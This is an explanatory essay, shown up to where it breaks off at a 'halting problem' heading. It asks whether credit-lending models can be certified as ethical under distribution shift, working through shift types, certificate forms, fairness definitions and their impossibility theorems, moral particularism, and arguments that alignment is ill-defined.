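# Can machine learning decisions be certified as ethical under distribution shift?

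## Decisions, changing data and certificates

A machine learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a set of past examples. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit. A lender may fit its model to loans from years of steady growth and still be using it in a recession, when people who would once have repaid lose their jobs. A distribution shift is any difference like this between the cases used to fit a model and the cases it is later applied to. Decisions that were fair and sensible before the shift may no longer be so after it, and the lender may not find out for years. The question is whether anyone can certify, in advance or as the decisions are made, that they will still be ethical.

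Upstart, an American company whose models approve and price loans for banks and investors, went through a mild version of this in 2025. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its models detected signs of economic strain that summer, approved somewhat fewer applicants and raised interest rates. The share of applications that ended in a loan fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter, a difference of some 66,000 loans on more than 2 million applications. The signs soon faded, and the chief executive, Dave Girouard, acknowledged that the model was "maybe overreacting", which he thought better than underreacting. The models can also err in the other direction. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) lists five quarters of personal loans from 2023 and 2024 that the company expects to fall short of their target returns, although returns can fall short for reasons other than misjudged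 risk, such as early repayment. The company treats all this as a matter of returns, but it is also a matter of fair treatment for a person who did not get a loan in August because of a signal that was gone by the autumn.

### Fitting and testing a model

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, describe how automated lending works. The lender collects old loans and notes, for each one, what it knew at the start (the credit score, the borrower's debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) and whether the borrower later defaulted. In logistic regression, the traditional model for this work, the probability of default is

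$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{e^{X\beta}}{1 + e^{X\beta}}$$

where $X$ lists the borrower's characteristics and $\beta$ the weight of each. The computer picks the weights under which the recorded outcomes were most probable. When a new application comes in, the lender puts the applicant's figures into the same formula, and a decision engine turns the resulting score into an approval, a refusal or a price.

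Before using the model, a careful lender keeps some of the old loans out of the fitting and counts how often the model errs on them. An error rate of 10% on 10,000 test loans gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9.4% to 10.6% for the error rate on the source distribution, the population of cases from which the training and test data came. This calculation assumes that each test loan was drawn at random from that population. More test loans would narrow the interval, but they would provide no information about the target distribution, the population of applicants on whom the lender uses the model, unless something else connects the two populations.

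*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), makes good generalisation conditional on enough data, suitable built-in assumptions, and new cases that come from the same distribution as the training data. Outside that distribution, a model can do arbitrarily badly. For example, a program for recognising cars may rely on the road in the background. It will score well on held-out photographs, because most of them also show a road, but it will do badly on photographs of cars parked on grass.

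Kiefer and Mayock measured how much this matters in lending. They took American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict the number of defaults in every year, which gave 169 pairs of years. A logistic model's total is exact for its own year by construction. For the house-purchase loans of 2007, however, the 2006 model predicted about 67,000 defaults, 37% fewer than the roughly 107,000 that occurred. For refinancing loans it predicted over 52% too few. When Kiefer and Mayock gave the models the actual later figures for house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment, the shortfalls shrank to 12% and 32%. Random forests, a more flexible machine learning method, typically did worse than logistic regression. The errors were modest where conditions stayed similar. For purchase loans of the next four years, a 2012 model's predictions were between 20%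 too low and 5% too high.

### Kinds of shift

Write $X$ for what the lender knows about an applicant and $Y$ for whether the applicant repays. One can split the population of cases in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor moves and which stays put. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, define covariate shift and label shift this way, and require the fixed factor to stay fixed within every social group.

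Under covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but applicants with the same file still repay at the same rate. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, it is wrong about 7.5% of all applicants. If half are, it is wrong about 17.5%, even though its error rate in each group is unchanged. The mix can also change in the lender's favour. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025), by Lesnik and Schäfer of the company Stratyfy, compares mortgages from 2006 and 2010 in data from Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American banks. The default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, which they attribute mostly to banks tightening their rules and no longer lending to risky applicants.

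Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while the people who repay, and the people who do not, each look the same on file as before. A possible instance comes from the online lending platform LendingClub. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, fitted models to its loans of 2013 and applied them to those of 2016, when the default rate had gone from 15.6% to 23.3%. If that was pure label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor,

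$$\frac{0.233/0.767}{0.156/0.844} \approx 1.64,$$

so that an applicant with a 10% risk now has one of about 15%, and the order of applicants from safest to riskiest does not change. The findings come close to this. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, their probabilities were off, and one common adjustment removed most of the discrepancy. But the data do not identify the cause. A general worsening of everyone's prospects could leave much the same trace, and the authors' diagnostics reacted only to the larger of the artificial changes that they injected as a control, so smaller changes may have escaped them. Usage also varies: *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) applies the term "label drift" to any change in the default rate. A change in the default rate is not enough for label shift in the strict sense, because covariate shift moves the default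 rate too, as the Fannie Mae loans show.

Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which means that people with the same file now repay at a different rate. Label shift also changes this quantity, but only by one common factor, which a correction for the new default rate undoes. Kiefer and Mayock estimated that, compared with a mortgage for less than 60% of the house's value, a mortgage with no down payment added about 18 percentage points to the risk of default for loans made in 2007, but only 0.9 points for purchase loans made in 2016. Part of that drop occurred because defaults had become rarer overall, but by a rough calculation this alone would have left an effect of about 3 points. In the University of Michigan news article *Subprime mortgage crisis*, the economist Uday Rajan attributes an earlier case to lenders' incentives. Their models ignored that lenders had less reason than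 before to gather information that appears on no form, such as how secure a borrower's job was. The same credit score could then represent a riskier borrower.

These changes often occur together, and one can hide another. Among Fannie Mae borrowers with credit scores below 706, defaults fell from 6.36% in 2006 to 2.77% in 2010. When Lesnik and Schäfer ran the 2006 model on the 2010 files, it predicted a default rate of only 2.4%. The 2010 borrowers had safer files overall, which hid the fact that borrowers with similar files were slightly riskier than in 2006.

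Some applicants are of a kind that the source distribution never or almost never produces. The literature calls these out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For example, a lender whose records contain only people with a credit history may start to take applications from recent immigrants who have none. The logistic formula returns a probability for any numbers entered, so these applicants get a decision like everybody else, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research problems in the field, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned of "silent and unpredictable bad decisions" in this sort of case.

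Finally, the model's own decisions can cause a shift. Chen and colleagues mention loan seekers who change their features in response to a lender's policy, or who give up applying. If a low credit card balance raises the score, applicants will learn to pay down the card in the week before they apply, and the balance will then predict repayment less well than it did in the past. The result may be a new mix of applicants, a new relation between their features and repayment, or both.

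### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender illustrates how each kind of shift affects decisions. Its applicants belong to two social groups, A and B. In both groups, the model approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 900 |
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 400 | 240 |
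| Would not repay | 500 | 600 |
| Approved among those who would not repay | 100 | 120 |
| Approved in total | 500 (50%) | 360 (40%) |

A real lender could not fill in this table, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The example assumes that these outcomes are known. Since the model's error rates are equal, whether the gap of 10 percentage points between the groups is unfair depends on the definition of fairness.

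Now suppose a large employer of group B closes, and the number in B who would repay falls from 300 to 180, while repayers and non-repayers each look the same on file as before. This is label shift within B. The model still approves 80% of the 180 repayers and 20% of the 720 non-repayers, so it approves 144 + 144 = 288 people, or 32% of B. The gap in approval rates between the groups has grown from 10 to 18 percentage points, although the model and its error rates have not changed.

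Concept shift can do the reverse. Suppose the 900 applications from B stay the same, but 60 of the 240 good risks that the model approves become bad ones because rents rise, which no application form records. The model receives the same files and makes the same decisions, so it still approves 40% of B. But it now approves 180 of the 240 people who would repay (75%) and 180 of the 660 who would not (27%), and half of its borrowers in B default, up from a third. A lender that monitors only applications and approval rates will not notice the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) treats this as a structural blind spot, because an indicator that detects changes in the inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Outcomes also arrive late. Kiefer and Mayock, for instance, use a mortgage's first 24 months to determine whether it counts as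 defaulted.

### What a certificate contains

A certificate, for the purpose of this question, is a checkable statement that a named system has a named property under named conditions, with a stated confidence. The lender could issue one from the table. It treats its 1,900 applicants as a random sample of the source distribution. The gap in approval rates is 0.10, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{900}} \approx 0.023,$$

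so a 95% interval for the true gap runs from about 5.5 to 14.5 points. The certificate could then read: this version of the model, with this cut-off for approval, approves groups A and B at rates that differ by at most 15 percentage points, among applicants from the source distribution, with 95% confidence.

Each of the certificate's four parts limits what a reader may conclude. The system is one version of the model with its cut-off, so a lender that refits its model every month needs a new certificate every month. The property covers approval rates but not interest rates, loan sizes or how applicants are refused. The condition is that applicants come from the source distribution. After the employer closes, this condition no longer holds and the gap is 18 points. The certificate is not false, but it has stopped applying just when somebody might want to rely on it. The 95% confidence describes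 the method, which gives a correct interval in about 95 of 100 samples. A mathematical proof needs no confidence level, though it still depends on its assumptions.

People often treat test scores, audit opinions and promises as if they were certificates. A test score, such as "90% correct on last year's loans", records what happened on certain cases. It becomes part of a certificate only when someone adds how those cases came about, which further cases the claim covers and how certain the claim is. An audit opinion is the judgement of a qualified person who has looked at the evidence. It may cover matters that no formula captures, but an outsider cannot rerun it and has to trust the auditor. A promise, such as "we will treat all applicants fairly", commits the lender to act in some way, perhaps to compensate people it has wronged. That can be more useful to an applicant than a theorem, but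 a promise doesn't describe the model, so it gives no reason to think that the model has any particular property today. A regulator's certification of a product usually combines several of these.

### Five forms of guarantee

The guarantee that sounds strongest covers every input. A lender might prove that changing the group entry in any file from A to B never changes the decision, or that a higher income never lowers the score. Such a guarantee does not depend on the distribution of inputs, so it holds under any distribution shift. However, it can only cover properties of the model's outputs alone. It cannot establish that the model approves people who will repay, because repayment depends on the world as well as on the file. It also cannot limit the gap between approval rates, because that gap depends on the population of applicants.

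A narrower guarantee covers only inputs near a given one. For one applicant's file $x$ and a distance $r$, it establishes that the decision is the same for every file within $r$ of $x$. For example, the applicant would have got the same decision if the lender had recorded any income within 500 dollars of the true one. This is useful against typing errors and small manipulations. But each applicant needs a separate calculation, and the decision for an applicant unlike anyone in the records may well be wrong even if it is the same for every nearby file.

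The certificate above guarantees an average over the source distribution. It allows any number of bad decisions about individuals as long as that average stays within the limit. Unlike the two previous forms, it can cover outcomes and group rates. The guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes.

One can try to keep the advantage and soften the lapse by guaranteeing the average for every target distribution that lies close enough to the source. Chen and colleagues work with statements of this kind. In outline,

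$$\text{if } D(T, S) \le B, \text{ then } \Delta(T) \le v,$$

where $S$ is the source and $T$ the target distribution, $D$ measures how far apart they are, $\Delta$ is the unfairness of the model's decisions and $v$ is the worst value that any permitted target can produce. The authors let $T$ be as unfavourable as the bound allows, which spares them a theory of how economies or applicants change. But the mathematics does not establish that the real shift will stay within $B$. Somebody has to argue for that on other grounds, before the change has happened.

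Long-run guarantees do not require even the bound. If the system gets feedback on its decisions and corrects itself, the average rate of some error approaches a target, say 5%, as the number of decisions grows, however the cases change. Over 10,000 decisions, a rate of 5% means 500 errors, and the guarantee allows all 500 to fall in one quarter and on group B. It also requires the lender to learn how each case turned out, which may take two years for a mortgage and may never happen for a refused applicant.

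### Sound and complete checks

A certificate relies on a check, a procedure that examines a system and passes or rejects it. A check is sound if it never passes a system that violates the property being certified, and complete if it never rejects a system that satisfies it. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by rejecting every system, as is completeness alone by passing every system.

Suppose a model is compliant if the entry for group never affects its decisions. One check runs each of the 1,900 files through the model twice, once with each entry, and passes the model if no decision changes. This check is complete, because a compliant model gives the same decision both times for any file. It is not sound, because the model may treat the groups differently on a file that is not among the 1,900. Another check inspects the program and passes it only if the model never receives the entry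 for group. This check is sound, because an entry the model never receives cannot affect its decisions, but it is incomplete, because it rejects a model that receives the entry and gives it a weight of zero.

An unsound check can pass a model that treats applicants wrongly, while an incomplete check can deprive the lender of an acceptable model. Soundness therefore matters more for a certificate that applicants will rely on. A statistical check can offer soundness only up to a stated risk, such as 5%, of passing a system that violates the property. Soundness also covers only the specification, the exact statement of the property to be checked. For example, the program-reading check soundly shows that a model does not use the entry for group, but it will pass a model that uses postcodes to much the same effect.

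## What "ethical" has to mean before it can be checked

Suppose the lender with the two groups of applicants refuses a roofer in group B who would have repaid. The refusal may have been wrong as a single act, since he was a good risk. We can also judge it by its consequences (he cannot replace his van and loses work), by the reasons for it, which may have included his postcode, or by the procedure, which may or may not have let him correct a mistake in his file. It is also part of a pattern, in which the model refuses 20% of the people who would repay in each group. Someone who looks only at this pattern will find nothing wrong, even if the roofer was wronged in several of the other ways.

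Of these, a pattern is the easiest to certify, because it consists of rates that an auditor can estimate from a sample. The auditor can also check a procedure from the lender's records, for instance whether refused applicants get an explanation and how often appeals succeed, although this mostly describes what the lender's staff do. They can check a single act if someone has written a rule for it, such as that the lender must approve anyone with a certain income and no debts. Consequences become known late, if at all, so a certificate issued in advance can cover only expected consequences, under assumptions about who will apply.

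The reasons for a decision are harder to check. A model has no motives, but rerunning it with altered entries in a person's file partly shows which entries affected the decision. The pattern of decisions alone does not show this, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proves with two imaginary lenders. For one lender, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, so two people with the same record can get different scores. For the other, the most accurate score is the person's income, which alone determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Score, group and repayment have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only these three quantities must give both lenders the same verdict, although one profiles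 people by group and the other does not seem to. Access to the features helps little without assumptions about what they mean and what causes what.

### Definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. With $\hat{Y} = 1$ for an approval and $G$ for the applicant's group,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

The lender violates this, because it approves 50% of A and 40% of B. A looser version, the "80% rule" of the American legal literature, takes the ratio of the two rates and uses 80% as the threshold. The lender's ratio is exactly 80%. After the large employer closes and approvals in B drop to 32%, the ratio falls to 64%.

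Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups repay at different rates. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 50% of A and 33% of B, a wider gap than the lender has now. Defenders of parity can answer that the difference in repayment may come from past mistreatment, in which case a perfect forecast passes on its effects. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to employment or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but difficult to justify for predictions of reoffending.

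Equalised odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares people whose outcomes are the same:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Here $Y = 1$ means the applicant would repay. The lender satisfies this exactly, with 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers approved in each group. A weaker form, equal opportunity, requires only equal approval rates among repayers. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues found that a single cut-off for everyone failed even this test, because black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default. Their remedy is a separate cut-off for each group. But then two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group, so the lender has to choose between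 equal opportunity and a proof that changing the group entry never changes a decision.

Neither definition protects the roofer as an individual. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that similar people should get similar treatment. Let $d(x,x')$ be a number between 0 and 1 that states how different two applicants are for the purpose of the loan, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of approval and refusal that the lender assigns to applicant $x$. Individual fairness requires

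$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x,x')$$

for every pair, where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off fails this test, because it approves one applicant with certainty and refuses another who is almost identical but falls just below the line. To comply, the lender would have to decide cases near the line partly by lottery. It could also comply by giving everybody the same chance, so the condition alone does not make the decisions any good.

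All the moral content of this definition is in $d$, the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying $d$ is one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They expect an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to supply it, and want it to be public and open to revision. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) treats two policyholders as similar if an actuarial risk score predicts similar losses for them. This is convenient, but it makes the fairness check depend on a prediction. If a concept shift makes the score wrong for one group, $d$ is wrong for that group too, and the check will still pass. The paper also summarises the sensitivity of prices by its 95th percentile, which leaves out the most extreme 5% of comparisons, the ones that the people concerned would complain about. A proof for every pair of applicants would be stricter,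 and is possible for some trained models, but it would have to use the same $d$.

### Why the definitions conflict

One might hope to satisfy all reasonable definitions at once. The lender's table already suggests otherwise. Write $p$ for the share of a group that would repay, $t$ for the share of repayers whom the model approves and $f$ for the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The group's approval rate is $pt + (1-p)f$. If equalised odds holds, $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, and the gap in approval rates is

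$$(p_A - p_B)(t - f) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.10.$$

This is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if $t = f$, in which case the model approves good and bad risks equally often and is useless.

Another natural demand is that an approval should mean the same thing in each group. Of the 500 people whom the lender approves in A, 400 repay, which is 80%. Of the 360 in B, 240 repay, which is 67%. Chouldechova's name for equality here is predictive parity. She derived an equation that connects it to the error rates. In the notation above, with $v$ for the share of approved applicants who repay,

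$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t.$$

For A this gives $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, and for B it gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, as it should. If $v$ is the same in both groups but $p$ is not, then $t$ and $f$ cannot both be equal across the groups unless the model approves no bad risks. The table shows what happens when the lender leaves group A unchanged and tries to fix one of the other measures for B.

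| | Group A | B now | B with equal share repaying | B with equal approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in total | 50% | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Approved among those who would not repay | 20% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 67% | 80% | 67% |

Both repairs rest on optimistic assumptions. In the column for an equal share repaying, the lender rejects 60 bad risks without losing any good ones, and in the last column, its 90 extra approvals include all 60 repayers whom it now refuses. Even under these assumptions, each repair breaks equalised odds.

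Chouldechova developed this result to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data from Broward County, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the labels are equally reliable and miss the same share of reoffenders in each group, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Both sides could therefore be right about the figures, but they disagreed about which figure matters. If, for example, a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, people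 who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months more in one group than in the other.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions on probability scores. Calibration within groups requires that, for instance, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group repay. Balance for the positive class requires that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for non-repayers. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each would repay, or if the data allow perfect prediction.

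The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let $y$ be the average score of repayers and $x$ that of non-repayers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, and therefore

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

If repayers average 0.7 in both groups, non-repayers must average 0.3 in A but 0.15 in B. With different base rates, the two groups can share the same $x$ and $y$ only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human loan officer who assigns probabilities to applicants.

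A lender that gives up one condition may still be able to meet the others, and the conflict is small where the base rates are close. But suppose that both groups repay at the same rate in the source distribution and a lender obtains a certificate for all three conditions. If a label shift then lowers the base rate in one group only, the theorem implies that at least one condition must fail, and refitting the model cannot restore all three unless its predictions are perfect. Which measure deteriorates depends on the shift. When the employer closed, equalised odds still held, but the share of approved applicants in B who repay fell from 67% to 50%. When rents rose, the gap in approval rates stayed at 10 points, but equalised odds no longer held. The lender therefore has to decide which property it cares about before it can know which shifts are dangerous.

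### Whether ethics fits into rules

Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Moral particularists, the most prominent of whom is Jonathan Dancy, go further and doubt that any rule, statistical or otherwise, captures what is ethical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a main motive for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history, and none they proposed has won wide agreement.

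Dancy's main argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a fact can support an action in one situation and be irrelevant in another, or even be "a reason on the other side" (quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, where the humour is usually a reason to make it but may count for nothing if the remark is also offensive. Similarly, in a loan application, a year without income counts against the applicant if she kept losing jobs, may count for nothing if she was nursing a dying parent, and may count in her favour if she was finishing a degree.

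Applied to machines, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A fact that supports a decision in one case can be irrelevant, or count against the same decision, in another.
2. So no finite set of rules settles which facts matter in every case and how they combine.
3. A computer program decides by applying a finite set of rules.
4. So no program can match good moral judgement in every case.

A shorter version of the argument applies to certificates and does not depend on how programs work. A specification is a finite rule. If no finite rule captures what is ethical, then a system can pass a sound check against any specification and still act wrongly.

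Many philosophers accept holism but deny that it implies there are no rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the generalists Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen point out that context can change the force of a reason in a regular way, which a longer rule could describe, such as "a year without income counts against the applicant unless she spent it on care or study". Dancy replies that such a rule, even if it existed, would be a "cosmic accident". That may trouble a philosopher who wants rules to explain morality, but it matters less to a lender, which only needs a rule that gives the right results. McKeever and Ridge also argue that experienced people often judge new cases well, which would be hard to explain if the relevant considerations followed no pattern. Critics answer that wise people may also fail in utterly novel circumstances. If so, people's ability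 to handle unprecedented cases is weaker evidence than it looks, for either side.

The premise about programs is also less obvious now that models are trained and nobody writes their rules. Particularists describe moral skill as a perception that people train through experience, and learning from examples is closer to that than to following a code. But a model with fixed weights is still a finite formula, so if no finite formula fits the correct verdicts, the model must get some of them wrong. A human brain is also finite, so particularists have to explain why people can do what no formula can.

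Purves, Jenkins and Strawser used an argument of this kind against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Their argument needs less than Dancy's full position. Mill, Ross and many Kantians accept moral principles but hold that applying them takes judgement, and Purves and colleagues argue that no computational procedure can supply that judgement. They dismiss the idea of copying a human mind in a computer as a minority view, so their case depends on a contested claim about minds as well as one about ethics. They also consider the objection a strong reason against such weapons, but one that could be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The question then becomes how often and how badly a system errs, rather than whether it gets every case right. Both can be measured, at least where people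 agree on what an error is.

Purves and colleagues also object even to a machine whose decisions are always right. They argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, and that deploying one is like sending a sociopathic soldier who happens to follow the laws of war. If they are right, no evidence about a system's decisions could remove this defect. The objection has some force for killing in war. A refused borrower, though, is more likely to care whether the decision rested on relevant facts, and the people who chose the model do have motives that one can examine.

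### Replies that narrow the task

One reply to the worry about rules is to limit the system to a small domain. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) consider explicit rules best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context of each decision. The designers choose the ethical theory before deployment and can verify that the system follows it. In one design they describe, the system has a ranked list of principles, such as avoiding harm to people and avoiding damage to property, and picks the action that violates the list least. But it relies on an external source to tell it which actions would violate which principles. A proof that the system follows the ranking doesn't cover that step, which involves much of what a particularist would call judgement. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues,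 2019), Adam Poulsen makes a similar proposal to let care robots make ethical decisions only within predetermined situations.

The reply works as long as the domain stays small. A rule about income gaps that was adequate for salaried applicants may be unjust to seasonal workers, and a distribution shift can bring in seasonal workers without anyone deciding to widen the domain. Whoever certifies such a rule must therefore also state which cases it was written for, and there must be a way to detect cases it was not written for.

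The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling offer a different reply. They accept that people's values differ and propose that AI systems follow principles produced by a fair process. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. The objection is correct, but the change may still be worthwhile, because people who will never agree on whether equal approval rates or equal error rates matter more may agree that borrowers should have a say in the choice, that the lender should not choose alone and that the reasons should be public. The incompatibility theorems make some such choice unavoidable. A certificate could then record that the model meets a standard and that a certain process produced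 that standard, though it could not establish that the process reached the right answer.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, start from cases instead of principles. According to Charisi and colleagues' description of the Andersons' method, each training case contains two possible actions and a label for which is more ethical. It also lists ethically relevant features of each action, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, with an integer for the degree to which each is present or absent. A program then searches for a general principle that reproduces the labels. For example, cases about patients who refuse treatment might yield the principle that a robot should accept a refusal unless the expected harm exceeds some level.

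This method starts from judgements about particular cases and produces an explicit principle that people can read and check. Its weak point is the list of features. If a case depends on something the list omits, such as whether the patient's family is pressuring her, the program will treat it like a case without that element. The principle also inherits any mistakes made by the people who supplied the verdicts. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the Andersons recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics, which restricts the method to areas of consensus. Much of lending lacks that consensus, as the dispute over fairness definitions shows. People do agree on some lending questions, though. For example, hardly anyone thinks a lender may refuse a person because of a typing error.

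### Facts that the system does not have

Even perfect principles have to be applied to facts, and a certificate has to judge a decision by what was knowable when it was made. Nobody can check decisions against facts that nobody has. Suppose a loan applicant's employer has secretly decided to close its plant next month, so a loan will leave her with a debt she cannot pay. Given all the facts, the lender should refuse or offer a smaller loan, but given the evidence it has, it should approve. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anybody knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same help could now be used to make a weapon. He points to negligence law, which also judges an act by what was knowable at the time.

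But a lender partly chooses what it knows about applicants. The input-selection problem, as the philosopher Björn Lundgren has called it, is deciding which facts a system must obtain before its decision counts as ethical. Suppose a model is wrong about 30 of 100 self-employed applicants, and six months of bank statements would reduce that to 15. The lender could spare 15 people a wrong decision, but all 100 would have to hand over records that reveal their doctors, their churches and their debts to relatives. Asking for more information also costs money and delays the loan. Whether the exchange is worth it is a moral question, and someone answers it before the model processes any applications.

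Most definitions of fairness take the inputs as given, so they can miss unfairness in the choice of inputs. If the application form is very short, the roofer may look exactly like people who default. The lender then treats everyone with the same answers alike and passes a test that requires similar decisions on similar files. If this is unjust, it is because the lender didn't ask how many orders he has. A shift can also make a previously harmless omission serious. For example, the lender's form never recorded rent, which did little damage until rents rose.

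Uncertainty about whether the roofer will repay is factual. More data or a better model can reduce it, and a probability expresses it well. Uncertainty about whether the lender owes group B equal approval rates or equal error rates is moral, and more loan records would not reduce it. Either kind can occur without the other. A model may assign a 99% probability that an applicant will repay a loan at 40% interest, because people like her repay even if they have to skip meals. It is still doubtful whether anyone should offer her the loan. Conversely, everybody may agree that a lender should not ruin a family, without knowing whether this loan would. The 95% confidence in the lender's certificate covers only sampling error, so it does not mean 95% confidence that the decisions are fair.

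Surveys fall between the two. A good survey can establish the fact of what borrowers consider fair. That is evidence about what is fair, but most people would not accept that majority approval makes a practice fair. Großmann separates the normative problem of choosing a standard from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. He adds a dynamic problem, because the standard may change.

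### When the standard changes

Großmann mentions views about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were widespread a few decades ago and that many people would now reject. Lending standards can change in the same way. Suppose a regulator allows a gap in approval rates of up to 15 percentage points today but only 8 points in three years. The same people apply, they repay as before, and the model makes the same decisions. The old certificate is still true, but it no longer establishes that the model meets the standard. $P(X,Y)$ has not changed, so this is not a distribution shift, and a program that compares new applications with old ones would not detect it.

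An AI system can also influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it, which Großmann calls performative target shift. If every lender starts to read bank statements, applicants may come to regard this as normal and, in a later survey, approve of a practice they once found intrusive. It is hard to tell whether they have learned something or merely given up, and a lender that treats the later survey as vindication assumes they have learned something.

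Großmann uses these points to argue that alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, is not well defined. He sees problems with two ways of judging it. If we infer misalignment from bad outcomes, almost any harm can count as misalignment in hindsight, and it is unclear how long to wait before judging. For example, if an AI system had invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, people at the time would have had no reason to object, yet severe harm decades later would make the invention count as an alignment failure. If we instead test the system against a standard fixed beforehand, we need a statement of human values, but these conflict with one another, differ between groups and change over time.

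The argument is persuasive against a single, permanent standard, but less so against a limited certificate. Großmann accepts that for narrow tasks people can specify an explicit target, such as a list of approved actions, and he recommends judging systems by standards fixed in advance. A lender can do this if it names the standard, who chose it and when, and the version of the model. It can also set a term after which the people who chose the standard must confirm or replace it. The length of that term will be a guess, because application and repayment data don't show when people have changed their minds about what a lender may do.

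## The argument that ethical behaviour is undecidable

According to an argument from the theory of computation, for almost any exact rule about what a decision system may do, nobody can write a program that determines from the code of every such system whether it will always follow the rule. If so, regulators could not rely on such a program even after the standard had been settled. Versions of the argument deal with armed robots, language models and AI systems that rewrite their own code. Most of them appeared as preprints or technical reports, without formal peer review, so each proof should be compared with the conclusion drawn from it.

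### The halting problem

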